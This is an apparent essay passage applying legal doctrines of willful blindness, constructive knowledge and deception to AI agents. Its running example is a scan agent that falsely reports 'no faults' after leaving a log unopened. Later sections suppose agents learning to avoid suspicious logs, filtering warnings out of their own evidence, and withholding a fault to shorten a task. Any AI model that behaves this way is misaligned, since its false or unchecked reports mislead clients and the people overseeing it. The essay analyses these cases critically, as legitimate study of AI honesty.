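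The Supreme Court interpreted the definition in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc* (2023). Two pharmacy companies, SuperValu and Safeway, had to tell public health insurance programmes their "usual and customary" drug prices. Whistleblowers alleged that both companies reported their full retail prices, although most cash customers paid much less for many drugs. They presented evidence that Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug, while reporting prices as high as $108. SuperValu executives had called their discount programme a "stealthy approach" in emails.

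The Seventh Circuit ruled for the companies. It reasoned that "usual and customary" was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have thought it meant retail prices, so what the companies themselves had thought did not matter. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The companies might have been excused if they had honestly misread the phrase, but they could not rely on a mistake that somebody else might have made.

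The Court also held that the test is what the defendant believed when submitting the claim, not an interpretation devised afterwards. Under this rule, a developer could not defend the scan agent by arguing that a reasonable operator might have read "see log" as routine wording. The developer would need evidence that the agent read the phrase that way when it wrote the report.

The Court cited Global-Tech in explaining deliberate ignorance, but required only awareness of "a substantial risk" that the statement is false and an intentional failure to take steps to check, rather than belief in a high probability that it is false. An agent with a credence of 0.4 that the log records a fault could meet this requirement. The avoidance would rarely matter in practice, because an agent that makes the claim despite being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false has already shown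 reckless disregard.

That still leaves out an agent that never noticed the risk. In some other areas of civil law, a person can be reckless for taking a risk so obvious that they should have known about it. The Court expressly left open whether this also counts as recklessness under the False Claims Act, which would extend the Act to people who suspected nothing.

### The five grades in Baden

The best-known attempt by an English judge to rank the states of mind between knowledge and innocent ignorance comes from Baden v. Société Générale (1983). A French bank had held about $4 million in a trust account for a Bahamian bank, then sent the money to an ordinary account in Panama on the Bahamian bank's instructions. The liquidators of several investment funds sued the French bank, arguing that it had knowingly assisted in a fraud. Mr Justice Peter Gibson ruled that it had not, and adopted a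 scale of five kinds of knowledge. The right-hand column below applies them to the scan.

| Grade | A scan agent in that position |
|---|---|
| 1. Actual knowledge | Reads the log and sees the fault |
| 2. Willfully shutting one's eyes to the obvious | Is almost sure of a fault and leaves the log closed to avoid confirming it |
| 3. Willfully and recklessly failing to make the inquiries an honest and reasonable person would make | Suspects a fault but treats checking as somebody else's job |
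| 4. Knowing circumstances that would indicate the facts to an honest and reasonable person | Sees an error code that would tell a reasonable operator there was a fault, and does not draw the conclusion |
| 5. Knowing circumstances that would put an honest and reasonable person on inquiry | Sees "see log", which would prompt a reasonable operator to look, and suspects nothing |

Judges have disagreed about which grades count as constructive knowledge. Gibson used the term for everything below actual knowledge, including shutting one's eyes. In Agip v. Jackson (1990), Mr Justice Millett grouped grades 2 and 3 with actual knowledge and left only 4 and 5 as possible cases of constructive notice. Millett's grouping fits the definitions of willful blindness and constructive knowledge better, because a person in grade 4 or 5 may have suspected nothing.

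In *Eagle Trust Plc. v. S.B.C. Securities Ltd*, Mr Justice Vinelott of the Chancery Division quoted with approval Millett's explanation of why the reason for failing to make an obvious inquiry matters. A man who foolishly suspected nothing, or whose suspicions were later allayed, "however unreasonably", was honest. If he suspected wrongdoing but did not want to know, or thought it "none of his business", he was dishonest and could not complain if a court treated him as knowing. This test would excuse the agent that reasons its way to a sincere credence of 0.95, but it would condemn the agent that suspects a fault and does not care. Some American tests for willful blindness would not condemn that second agent.

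Vinelott also distinguished knowledge from notice, a term from property law. A person who has received a document may have "actual notice" of its contents without having read it. In this sense, an agent with the log in its working folder has notice of the fault but no knowledge of it. Vinelott held that constructive notice was not enough to make someone liable for knowingly assisting in a fraud. But a court could infer knowledge if an honest and reasonable person would have realised what was happening and the defendant offered no explanation.

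In 1995 Lord Nicholls, in another case about assisting a breach of trust, called knowledge a "gradually darkening spectrum", and British judges have since moved away from the Baden scale. They still use constructive notice in disputes over property. Under the Privy Council's decision in *Credit Agricole v Papadimitriou* (2015), a bank has constructive notice if it should have recognised another person's probable right from facts it already had, or if it should have made inquiries that would have revealed such a right. Knowing that a right is merely possible does not oblige the bank to inquire. An AI agent that misunderstands an error code on its screen resembles the first bank, while one that should have opened the log resembles the second. Judging the second agent requires some view of what a reasonable system would have checked.

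### Opinions that imply an inquiry

Under some rules, the speaker's knowledge does not matter. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue a company without proving that it intended to deceive them. They can sue if the registration statement the company files before selling shares contains an untrue statement of an important fact, or leaves out a fact needed to stop the document from being misleading.

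In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how these rules apply to opinions. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares then also sued, but they did not claim that its belief was insincere.

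Justice Elena Kagan held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Her example was a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor has just released a better one. The executive's statement is untrue, "however innocently" she made it, but if she had said "I believe" the televisions have the highest resolution, her statement would have been true because she did believe it.

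An honest opinion can still mislead people about its basis. If a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, investors may wrongly assume that it made a serious legal inquiry. Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, Kagan held that the company is liable if it leaves out important facts about its inquiry or knowledge, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement in context. But a company does not mislead investors merely by omitting some fact that points the other way, and investors cannot sue merely because it did not explain the basis for its opinion. They must identify particular facts whose omission made the opinion misleading.

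A similar rule for AI reports would close a loophole in the scan example. An agent that writes "No faults have come to my attention" has told the literal truth, but a client who asked for the results would expect it to have read them. The agent omitted the specific fact that it never opened the log, which the client could prove from a record of its actions without estimating its credence. The rule would clear an agent that wrote "I have not opened the log, but I expect it is clean."

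### The Federal Trade Commission's standard

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can call a practice deceptive without proving that the company knew the truth or intended to mislead anyone. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not even have to show that a consumer formed a false belief, although the traditional definition of deception requires one.

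The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. A company that advertises "tests show no faults" without having read the test results can therefore be guilty of deceptive advertising even if it sincerely expected good results.

The FTC's test resembles Tarsney's definition of a deceptive statement because both depend on the effect on the listener. The FTC's test is narrower, however, because it also requires materiality. The false claim that a seahorse emoji exists would rarely affect what anyone buys, so it would probably not be deceptive under that test.

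Congress allowed the FTC to call a practice deceptive without proving knowledge, but knowledge can still affect the punishment. When the FTC seeks civil penalties in court from a company that has broken one of its rules on deceptive practices, it must show either actual knowledge or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", which is constructive knowledge.

### Indifference to truth

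Some speakers neither know the truth nor avoid learning it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described them in *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay republished as a book in 2005. A liar has to keep track of what he thinks is true to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without caring whether it is true. He hides this indifference from his listeners, who assume he is trying to get things right.

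An agent that leaves the log closed because it fears bad news is willfully blind, and might open the same log if it expected good news. An indifferent agent would leave the log closed either way. The difference does not matter under Derry if neither agent believes its report, but the indifferent agent may not meet tests of willful blindness that require avoidance or a motive.

Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference in language models in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). Their Bullshit Index is

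BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's credence that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. Suppose an agent's credences that four scans were clean are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If it reports the first two as clean and the others as faulty, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it reports the first and third as clean, r falls to about 0.16 and the index rises to about 0.84. An agent that reversed every verdict would also score about 0.01, because a consistent liar's statements depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do.

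The researchers found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide training, significantly raised the index. They also classified bullshit into four forms: empty rhetoric, weasel words, misleading use of true statements, and unverified claims. The scan agent's all-clear is an unverified claim. But the index describes a pattern across many statements, so a high score cannot show that an agent disbelieved any particular report.

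### Is a confident guess fraudulent?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how often models answer factual questions incorrectly when they could have declined to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

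The firm calls this share the hallucination rate, but it is not a rate of fraud. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and a model has credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three dates. If it states the most likely date without hedging, it doesn't believe its answer if belief requires a credence above 0.5. A model that states a wrong date with a credence of 0.95 is honestly mistaken, like the tramway directors. If the first answer is also wrong, both raise the hallucination rate equally.

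Lord Diplock drew a similar line in Horrocks v. Lowe (1974), a defamation case quoted by Alexi, a legal research company. He treated a person who publishes a falsehood without caring whether it is true as if they knew it was false. But he distinguished this indifference from "carelessness, impulsiveness or irrationality in arriving at a positive belief". On this distinction, a model is careless if it jumps to a firm but foolish conclusion. It is closer to indifferent if it states a date it does not believe.

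Even a low credence may not be enough for fraud. An earlier judge had said that people who assert things they are ignorant of are as responsible as if they knew those things were false. Herschell took this to cover only people who were aware of their ignorance, since otherwise every innocent mistake would be fraud. A model might assign a low probability to its answer without registering in any usable way that it is guessing. A reasoning trace that reads "not sure, but I'll give 1874" would be much better evidence of awareness than the probability alone.

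A confident guess can therefore be reckless in Derry's sense if the model registered that it did not know the answer but worded a false one as though it did. It would be deceit only if someone was meant to rely on the answer, which is doubtful in a benchmark but likely when a user asks for help. "My best guess is 1874" would not qualify, because the model would be presenting the date only as a guess.

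### The scan under each standard

The table compares four agents that each tell the client the scan found no faults, although it found one. It assumes that each rule applies to such reports and that the client relied on the agent's report. "Yes" means that the agent's conduct or the report meets the standard.

| Standard | Suspects a fault (0.7), leaves the log closed | Has reasoned its way to 0.95 that the scan was clean | Never registers "see log" | Reads the log, but a display error hides the fault |
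|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Only if 0.7 counts as belief | No | No | No |
| Willful blindness under Global-Tech | Doubtful without an act | No, unless it avoided the log while strongly suspicious | No | No |
| Fraud under Derry | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| False Claims Act | Yes | Probably not | Undecided | No |
| Baden grades 2 and 3 | Probably | No | No | No |
| Baden grades 4 and 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
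| Negligent misrepresentation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Section 11, as applied in Omnicare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FTC deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As the standard drops, the word "deceptive" becomes less informative about the agent. Under Derry, it means that the agent told the client something it did not believe, which is a reason to distrust its other reports, including those that nobody can easily check. If constructive knowledge is enough, the word means only that a reasonable agent would have discovered the fault, so it no longer distinguishes an agent that suspected the truth from one that overlooked two words. Herschell warned against "blurring the distinction between carelessness and fraud".

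Under the FTC's standard, even the agent that read the log carefully has made a deceptive report. The label is useful to the client, who needs a correction whatever the agent believed, but it doesn't show what to fix. Repairing the display would keep that agent from making the same error again, while an agent that reports things it does not believe would need retraining or closer supervision.

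## Why avoiding knowledge might count as knowing

Two arguments could justify convicting a willfully blind person of a crime that requires knowledge. The first is that the person does know the fact, because refusing to confirm a belief does not remove it. The second is that the person does not know it, but is as much to blame as someone who does.

Lawyers often confuse two views of willful blindness, one that treats it as an exception to the requirement of knowledge and another that treats it as part of what "knowledge" means. In 1994, Husak and Callender pointed out in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* that the English scholar Glanville Williams had taken the first view in one book and the second in a later book, without mentioning that he had changed his mind.

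If a willfully blind AI agent really knows the truth, its false report can meet the traditional definition of deception. If the agent doesn't know the truth but is as blameworthy as one that does, its report is deceptive by analogy at most, and the analogy works only if it makes sense to blame the agent.

### Belief without a conscious thought

The argument that willfully blind people know begins with the fact that people believe many things they are not thinking about. Philosophers call a belief occurrent if the person is thinking about it, and dispositional if the person could quickly bring it to mind when asked. On a dispositional account, to believe something is largely to be ready to speak, act and react as if it were true.

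Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, gives the example of a driver who puts a loaded gun in his briefcase and sets off for work minutes later. He is not thinking about the gun when police stop him, but he still seems to be carrying it knowingly. If he had put it there a year ago and forgotten, he presumably would not know he was carrying it.

People who avoid a fact may likewise keep it out of their thoughts without ceasing to believe it. Husak and Callender accept that many willfully ignorant defendants believe the incriminating fact. Most would admit it if they had to answer sincerely, and their lack of surprise when officers find drugs also suggests that they believed it. In the master's thesis *Self-Deception and Wilful Ignorance*, Penhall-Jones (2022) goes further and calls their ignorance "purported" because they already have some understanding of what they claim not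 to know.

On this view, the scan agent may have had a belief about a fault even if its reasoning trace never mentions one, because it might have answered "probably" if asked whether the log recorded a fault. Whether language models have dispositions stable enough to count as beliefs is disputed.

Even on a dispositional account, not every case of willful blindness counts as knowledge. Husak and Callender imagine a stranger abroad who offers tourists $100 each to carry suitcases home but refuses to reveal what is inside. When the tourists hesitate, he assures them that some of the suitcases are empty, but doesn't say which. If there are three tourists and two empty suitcases, each tourist should think that their own suitcase is probably empty and would bet against finding drugs in it. Yet a tourist who takes the money and does not look seems just as willfully ignorant as one who accepted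 a single suspicious suitcase.

Knowing something requires believing it, so the tourist carrying the drugs, who does not believe they are there, does not know about them. Simons notes that some philosophers separate belief from credence, which would allow a man to believe there are drugs in his car while putting the chance at 5%. But that combination looks irrational, and nothing suggests the tourists think this way.

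Relying too heavily on dispositions would also erase the difference between carelessness and recklessness. Simons describes a driver who is absorbed in conversation and hits a pedestrian he has not noticed. The driver would admit, if asked, that he pays less attention to the road when he talks. If that counted as awareness of the risk, nearly every careless driver would be reckless.

### The diamond and the ruby

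Most philosophers think knowledge requires true belief and some form of justification, such as good evidence, although Simons finds it unclear whether criminal law requires justification. Husak and Callender use the justification requirement to argue that many willfully ignorant people lack knowledge even when their beliefs are true.

In one example, two men have each found a gem. Smith correctly believes that his is a diamond. It looks and feels like one, and most of his friends agree, but he has no way to test it and not enough evidence to know. Jones has the same evidence and the same belief. He also has a ruby and knows that a diamond would scratch it, but he does not run the test because he does not want to know the result.

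Smith does not know that his gem is a diamond, so Jones doesn't either. Refusing a test cannot give Jones the knowledge that the test would have given him, though it may be good evidence to others that he suspects the truth.

Two scan agents might each think there is a 70% chance that a log records a fault. One lacks permission to open the log, and the other prefers not to. The second agent may be worse for avoiding the log, but it doesn't know any more than the first about what the log records.

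Husak and Callender leave open the possibility that willfully ignorant people sometimes know what they avoid confirming. The facts that discourage someone from looking are often strong evidence, as when a courier overhears people discussing the drugs in his suitcase. If he opened the suitcase and saw a bag of white powder, most people would say he knew he was carrying drugs, even though a chemical test would be better evidence. What he overheard might therefore be enough for him to know without opening it.

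Sarch (2017), in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, doubts that such a person should be called willfully ignorant, since someone who knows a fact is not ignorant of it. For an AI agent, this is mostly a question of labels. If an error code has already given the agent a credence of 0.99 that there is a fault, and there is one, the agent has actual knowledge by any ordinary standard, and nobody needs to show that it avoided the log.

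### The equal culpability thesis

Courts usually justify the doctrine by claiming that willfully blind people are as blameworthy as people who know. In Global-Tech, Justice Alito gave this as the traditional rationale. Philosophers call it the equal culpability thesis.

Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, illustrates the appeal of treating willful blindness as knowledge with the chief executive of a fictional company, CarCo. The executive suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he would rather spend the money on a new headquarters, and he orders them never to raise the subject again. The managers are in fact faking the tests. Many people would think him no better than an executive who had read proof of the fraud.

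Sarch states the broadest form of the thesis by comparing two people who commit an act that is a crime only if the person knows a certain fact. The two people and their actions are identical, except that one knows the fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. According to the thesis, the willfully ignorant person is at least as culpable as the one who knows.

A willfully ignorant person has to be compared with someone who acted knowingly in the same situation. Sarch considers a weaker version, in which the willfully ignorant person need only be as culpable as somebody who could be guilty of the crime. He rejects it because it could count a careless accountant as having knowingly assisted a fraud that he never noticed. A secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with the fraud may be only slightly to blame, although she knows about it, and the accountant could easily be as blameworthy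 as she is.

Even the better version has counterexamples. In one from Sarch, Patty suspects that her son's crate contains something illegal. She helps him transport it and deliberately does not look inside, because she wants to preserve their relationship. She would have refused to help if she had been certain. She seems less blameworthy than a mother who knows what is in the crate and moves it anyway.

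Deborah Hellman, in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), discusses professionals who have good reasons not to investigate. A defence lawyer may have doubts about a client's planned testimony, and a doctor may wonder whether a patient in pain is reselling prescribed drugs. Hellman argues that both can be justified in not checking their suspicions, because their work depends on trust. She would therefore blame people for contrived ignorance only if they were unjustified in choosing to remain ignorant.

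Husak and Callender try to exclude harmless cases by requiring a desire to avoid blame or liability, much as Judge Kleinfeld did in Heredia. This requirement would protect Patty, but it might also protect the CarCo executive, because he wanted the money for his headquarters. Sarch rejects it.

Husak and Callender do not endorse the equal culpability thesis. They think nobody has an adequate theory for measuring degrees of blame, and they suspect that many willfully ignorant drug couriers are less culpable than the people who organise the trade. Like Kennedy in Jewell, they argue that equal blame would not be enough to convict someone of the same crime. A would-be assassin whose shot misses may be as blameworthy as one whose shot kills, but a court cannot convict him of murder when nobody has died.

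The same objection applies to judgments of deception. An agent that avoided the log may be as bad as one that read it and lied, but that does not make the first agent a liar. Anyone who wants to call both deceptive should either use a definition that covers both or state openly that they are imputing knowledge to the first agent.

### What the agent would have done if it had known

One way to tell the worst cases from the others, called the counterfactual test, is to ask whether the person would have acted the same way if they had known the truth.

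*Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) describes how defence lawyers avoid unwelcome facts to preserve deniability. They rarely ask a client "Did you do it?" Instead, they ask what evidence the police have, and cut the client off if he seems too eager to confess.

Luban sorts people who deliberately keep themselves ignorant into foxes and ostriches. A fox already intends to do wrong and avoids knowing so that he will have a defence. Luban considers him as culpable as any other willful wrongdoer. An ostrich avoids the truth because she does not want to face it. Luban judges her by what she would have done if she had known. She is as culpable as a knowing wrongdoer if she would have gone ahead anyway, but less so if she would have stopped. The legal scholar Alan Michaels proposed a similar test.

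The test gives a plausible result for Patty, who would have refused to move the crate. But we could also use it to blame people for things they have not done. Simons discusses Deborah, who is driving carefully and within the speed limit, but is so callous that she would keep driving even if she believed it was far more dangerous than it is. Her callousness is a serious flaw, but she is not driving recklessly. Similarly, an agent that reads a clean log and truthfully reports no faults has not deceived anyone, even if it would have lied about a fault.

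The counterfactual test can also be too lenient. Sarch describes Jeff, who resembles Luban's fox except that he could not bring himself to commit the crime with full knowledge. His ignorance makes the crime possible for him. Under the test, this counts in his favour, because he would have stopped if he had known.

This is a serious problem for judging AI. Suppose developers train an agent to always report the faults it knows about. If the agent also does better when it has no faults to report, it may learn not to open suspicious logs. The counterfactual test would treat this agent more leniently than one that would have lied, although the client receives the same false all-clear. With software, researchers don't have to guess what the agent would have done had it read the log, because they can re-run it with the log already open.

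### Sarch's duty to investigate

Sarch replaces the counterfactual test with a duty to inform oneself. Under his restricted equal culpability thesis (quoted in full in Webster 2021), a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one only if the ignorance involves a sufficiently culpable breach of that duty. The person is culpable both for acting despite a suspicion and for failing to investigate. In a review of *Criminally Ignorant*, Ferzan explains that Sarch considers these two kinds of culpability together equivalent to knowledge.

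This thesis rests on Sarch's broader theory of blame, which holds that an action is culpable to the extent that it shows too little regard for other people's legally protected interests. A lawyer who doesn't test a client's story because of a professional obligation may show no such disregard. Sarch also thinks a decision to remain ignorant can be nearly justified. For example, a drug company might skip a study of a risk to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of an effective treatment. Even if that decision is wrong, Sarch considers it less bad than selling a drug that the company knows will seriously harm some patients.

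The scan agent has no comparable excuse, but it is still unclear how much blame its failure to look should add. If its credence that there is a fault is 0.95, it is already close to knowing, so the failure needs to add little blame to match that of an agent that knows. If its credence is 0.3, it thinks its all-clear is probably true, while an agent that has read about the fault is certain that the same report is false. Skipping a two-second check would have to be bad enough to make up for that difference, and Sarch's thesis provides no way to measure whether it is. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe tried to provide one using expected utility, but Sarch replied in *Ignorance Lost* (2018) that Yaffe's proof fails in some realistic cases.

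The duty to investigate may also be absent when the client most needs protection. If the developer had forbidden the agent to open logs to save money, the agent would arguably have breached no duty, but an unqualified all-clear would mislead the client just as much.

Sarch treats motivated reasoning separately. He describes a host who should realise that his salad dressing may contain seafood. The host dislikes a guest who has a seafood allergy, and that dislike subconsciously keeps the danger out of his mind, so he never checks. Sarch classes this as negligence rather than willful ignorance, because the host suspects nothing, but he argues that the law should treat some cases of motivated ignorance as recklessness. An agent that reasons its way to a credence of 0.95 that the log is clean might fall into this group, though even then Sarch would not impute knowledge to it.

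### What someone should have known

Constructive knowledge needs a different defence because it can apply to people who suspected nothing. Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, bases it on what other people are entitled to expect. A person should have known a fact if three conditions hold:

1. Someone else has, or would have, legitimate expectations about what the person knows or has found out.
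2. The person could meet those expectations only by knowing the fact.
3. The person does not know it.

Goldberg claims, more controversially, that all three can hold even if the person could not have known the fact from the evidence they had at the time. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without having read a recent safety warning. Nothing on her desk suggests that the drug is dangerous, but she should have known, because her patient can reasonably expect her to keep up with such warnings. Similarly, a client who asks an agent to run a scan and report the result can expect it to know what the scan found, even if the words "see log" meant nothing to it.

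Evidentialists, who hold that justification depends only on evidence, object to letting such expectations decide what a person is justified in believing. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes a 1985 statement of the view by Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who judge a belief by the evidence a person has, "however one came to possess that evidence". On this view, the doctor may be a bad doctor, but her belief that the drug is safe is justified if the evidence she has supports it, even if there is a warning she has not read.

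Goldberg favours the theory of normative defeat, under which evidence that a person should have had can undermine the justification for a belief. He gives his reasons in *Normative expectations in epistemology* but does not claim to have proved the theory. *Unpossessed evidence revisited* calls it a minority view.

The two sides can agree that the doctor should have known about the warning. They disagree about whether her failure to read it makes her belief unjustified. Neither side claims that she did know. Goldberg's argument therefore supports holding someone to a standard of constructive knowledge, but not saying that they lied.

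Each position has trouble with some AI cases. Goldberg's depends heavily on which expectations are legitimate. A user may expect a chatbot to know that a bridge closed this morning, even though it has no access to the news. That expectation seems reasonable if the company advertised live traffic information, but it is harder to defend if the screen displays a warning that the chatbot's information is a year old. The same chatbot, with the same evidence, could therefore fail Goldberg's test in the first case but not the second.

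An agent that arranges its own evidence is a hard case for evidentialism. Suppose an agent sets up a filter that removes warnings from scan logs, then starts a new session with no memory of the filter. The filtered log looks clean, and the agent confidently reports no faults. An evidentialist can criticise the earlier decision to install the filter, but must still accept that the belief is reasonable, because the evidence the agent now has supports it. That might be the right verdict on the second session, but it would be a poor basis for trusting the system as a whole.

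### How people judge willful ignorance

Simons thinks courts should narrow or, preferably, suspend the willful blindness doctrine until research shows that people can apply it accurately and consistently. Psychologists have begun to study how ordinary people judge such cases. *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* (Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments about chief executives who approve harmful products.

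In one story, Taylor must decide whether to launch a fertilizer that might harm wildlife. A new study shows that it does. Taylor reads a report that either states the study's finding, omits the study, or mentions the study but not its finding. If the report omits only the finding, Taylor either looks it up or decides not to. Taylor then launches the product and wildlife dies.

The first experiment had 201 participants. Each read four stories, one for each way the executive could come to know or not know about the harm. They rated from 0 to 10 how responsible the executive was and how likely the executive had thought the harm was. In the second experiment, the researchers also told the 395 participants what the executive believed. The knowing executives were 100% sure of the harm, while the ignorant ones put the chance at either 20% or 50%. The averages below are estimates from the researchers'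 statistical models.

| Executive | Responsibility, first experiment | Believed likelihood of harm, first experiment | Responsibility, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know because the report omitted the study | 6.2 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Chose not to look up the finding | 7.9 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Learned the finding from the report | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Chose to look up the finding | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

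In the first experiment, choosing not to look raised responsibility ratings by about 1.7 points. Participants also inferred that the willfully ignorant executive had thought harm more likely, which could partly explain the difference. When the second experiment specified the executive's beliefs, the gap shrank to about 0.9 points. Participants also thought the willfully ignorant executive would have been more likely to launch the product even with full knowledge.

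The third experiment tested that second inference with 194 participants. All the executives were ignorant and put the chance of harm at 50%. The stories stated whether the executive would still have launched the product after learning of the harm. Participants rated executives who would have launched it anyway about 1.2 points more responsible than those who would have stopped. Willful ignorance added about 0.6 points less responsibility for the executives who would have launched anyway than for the others. It still added some, but the exact amount is uncertain because the published estimate of its average effect lies outside its own margin of error, apparently because of a misprint.

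These results fit poorly with either justification for the doctrine. Participants thought the willfully ignorant executive believed in the harm much less strongly than the knowing one. They also did not hold the two equally responsible, although the gap was small in the second experiment. Participants were less sensitive to probability than the law is. Raising the ignorant executive's credence from 20% to 50% did not clearly change how responsible they held the executive, although a court that requires belief in a high probability might find neither level sufficient.

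The experiments were about people responsible for physical harm, so they cannot show how the public would judge a false statement by an AI system. A responsibility rating also doesn't establish that the executive knew or lied.

*A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews several related studies of what people infer about someone's character. One of them, Kirfel and Hannikainen's *Why blame the ostrich?* (2023), found that willful ignorance counted against defendants who suspected they were involved in a crime, whether or not the suspicion was reasonable. Husak and Callender, by contrast, require good reasons for the suspicion, to avoid condemning people who are merely paranoid.

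Kirfel and Hannikainen also asked participants to predict how defendants would behave in a game about dividing money. Participants expected unsuspecting defendants to share fairly and willfully ignorant ones to steal. They saw willfully ignorant defendants as more antisocial than unsuspecting ones, but less so than those who knew. Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024), also in the review, found that people blamed willfully ignorant agents less when the missing information was costly to obtain.

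When a person avoids information, others may be right to conclude that the person is selfish or likely to steal, because they partly understand human motives. They have much less reason to conclude the same about an AI agent that doesn't open a log.

### Avoidance without blame

The equal culpability thesis, Sarch's duty-based version of it, and Luban's use of the counterfactual test all depend on blame, so they apply to an AI system only if it is a moral agent. Roughly, this means that it can understand why it should not mislead people and act on that understanding. If it cannot, these arguments may still apply to the people who built or deployed it, but they give no reason to treat the system itself as if it knew.

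Arguments about incentives do not require moral agency. Sarch points out that if ignorance were always a defence, people would have a reason to commit crimes without finding out the facts. *Willful Ignorance in Legal Contexts* (Dong, 2025) models penalties for failing to inquire that depend on the harm and on the cost and accuracy of inquiry. In this model, penalties rather than morality deter people. A developer could likewise penalise an agent in training for not opening logs, and would not need to decide whether the agent deserved blame.

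Whatever an agent's moral status, whether it believed its report and how good its evidence was also matter to the people who rely on it. Goldberg's account is also useful if "should have known" means only that the system failed to provide the knowledge its users could reasonably expect. Even the counterfactual test can help predict whether an agent will become reliable. A client's order to read every log might make an agent reliable if it would have told the truth about a fault, but the order won't be enough if it would have lied.

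Avoidance can make an agent's reports worse even if nobody is to blame. Suppose 20 of 100 scans have faults, and an agent opens 70 of the logs at random. On average, it finds 14 of the faults and misses 6. If it reports those 14 and declares the other 86 scans clean, about 7% of its all-clears are false.

A second agent also opens 70 logs, but it chooses the ones that look safe. It finds 4 faults and reports them. It leaves the 30 most suspicious logs closed, 16 of which record faults, and declares those scans clean. Of its 96 all-clears, 16 are false, or about 17%. Both agents did the same amount of checking, but the second used its suspicions to decide where not to look. If it had told its client which logs it skipped, she could have found every remaining fault by opening those 30.

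## Deciding whose knowledge counts: the model, a group of agents or the company

So far, one agent has run the scan, handled the log and written the report, but developers often split such work among several. Suppose a company sells a security service in which one agent, the reader, opens the log and records the fault in a work file. Another, the writer, cannot see the log or the work file. It receives only a message that the scan has finished, and it tells the client that the scan found no faults.

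The reader knew about the fault but told the client nothing, and the writer made a false statement but had seen no sign of the fault. Judged separately, neither meets the traditional definition of deception. If they count as one system, that system knew about the fault and reported that there was none. It would then meet the knowledge condition, but someone would still have to show that it misled the client on purpose.

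Both agents may be copies of the same model, so saying that "the model" knew does not show which agent knew. Copies have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so both agents would know anything they learned in training, such as that this scanner writes "see log" only after a fault, if training taught them that. But the reader learned about this particular fault from its context, the text available to a model while it works, and the writer's context did not contain that information. Only the weights and the writer's own context could have influenced what the writer wrote.

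It also matters why the fault never reached the writer. An engineer may have misnamed a field in the work file. The reader may have withheld the fault because reporting it would have prolonged its task, in which case it used the writer much as a liar uses an innocent messenger. Or the company may have cut the link between the agents to keep faults out of its reports.

### Agency and the directing mind

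A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute other people's knowledge to it. Under American agency law, a company generally knows what an employee knows if the fact is material to the employee's duties. AI agents are not agents in this legal sense, which requires a person, but the rule is easy to apply by analogy. Recording faults was the reader agent's job, so the company knew about the fault. The rule does not, however, attribute the reader agent's knowledge to the writer agent.

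Even then, the company may not have committed fraud. In Armstrong v. Strain, an English case from the early 1950s, the owner of a bungalow knew that it had subsided. His estate agent, who did not know, told the buyers that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. The courts found no deceit, because the agent believed what he said and the owner did not know that he would say it. Mr Justice Devlin, the trial judge, reasoned that two innocent states of mind cannot be combined into a dishonest one. The owner would have been liable if he had deliberately kept the agent ignorant in the hope that he would mislead buyers.

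English criminal law has traditionally been stricter about whose knowledge counts. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes the identification doctrine, under which a company's mind is that of the people who form its "directing mind and will". In Tesco v. Nattrass (1972), a shop assistant put full-price washing powder on the shelves while a poster still advertised a lower price. She did not tell the store manager, who failed to check. The House of Lords held that the manager was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's own. By that standard, an AI agent that reads logs is surely too junior as well, so a large company could count as ignorant of almost everything its systems find.

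Meridian v. Securities Commission (1995) offers a way to decide whose knowledge counts as a company's. Two investment managers used Meridian's funds to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling Meridian's board. A statute required investors to disclose such a stake as soon as they knew, or should have known, that they held it. In the Privy Council, Lord Hoffmann held that judges should ask whose knowledge the particular rule was meant to cover. This statute was meant to secure fast disclosure, so the managers' knowledge counted as Meridian's. Otherwise, a board would benefit from monitoring its managers as little as possible.

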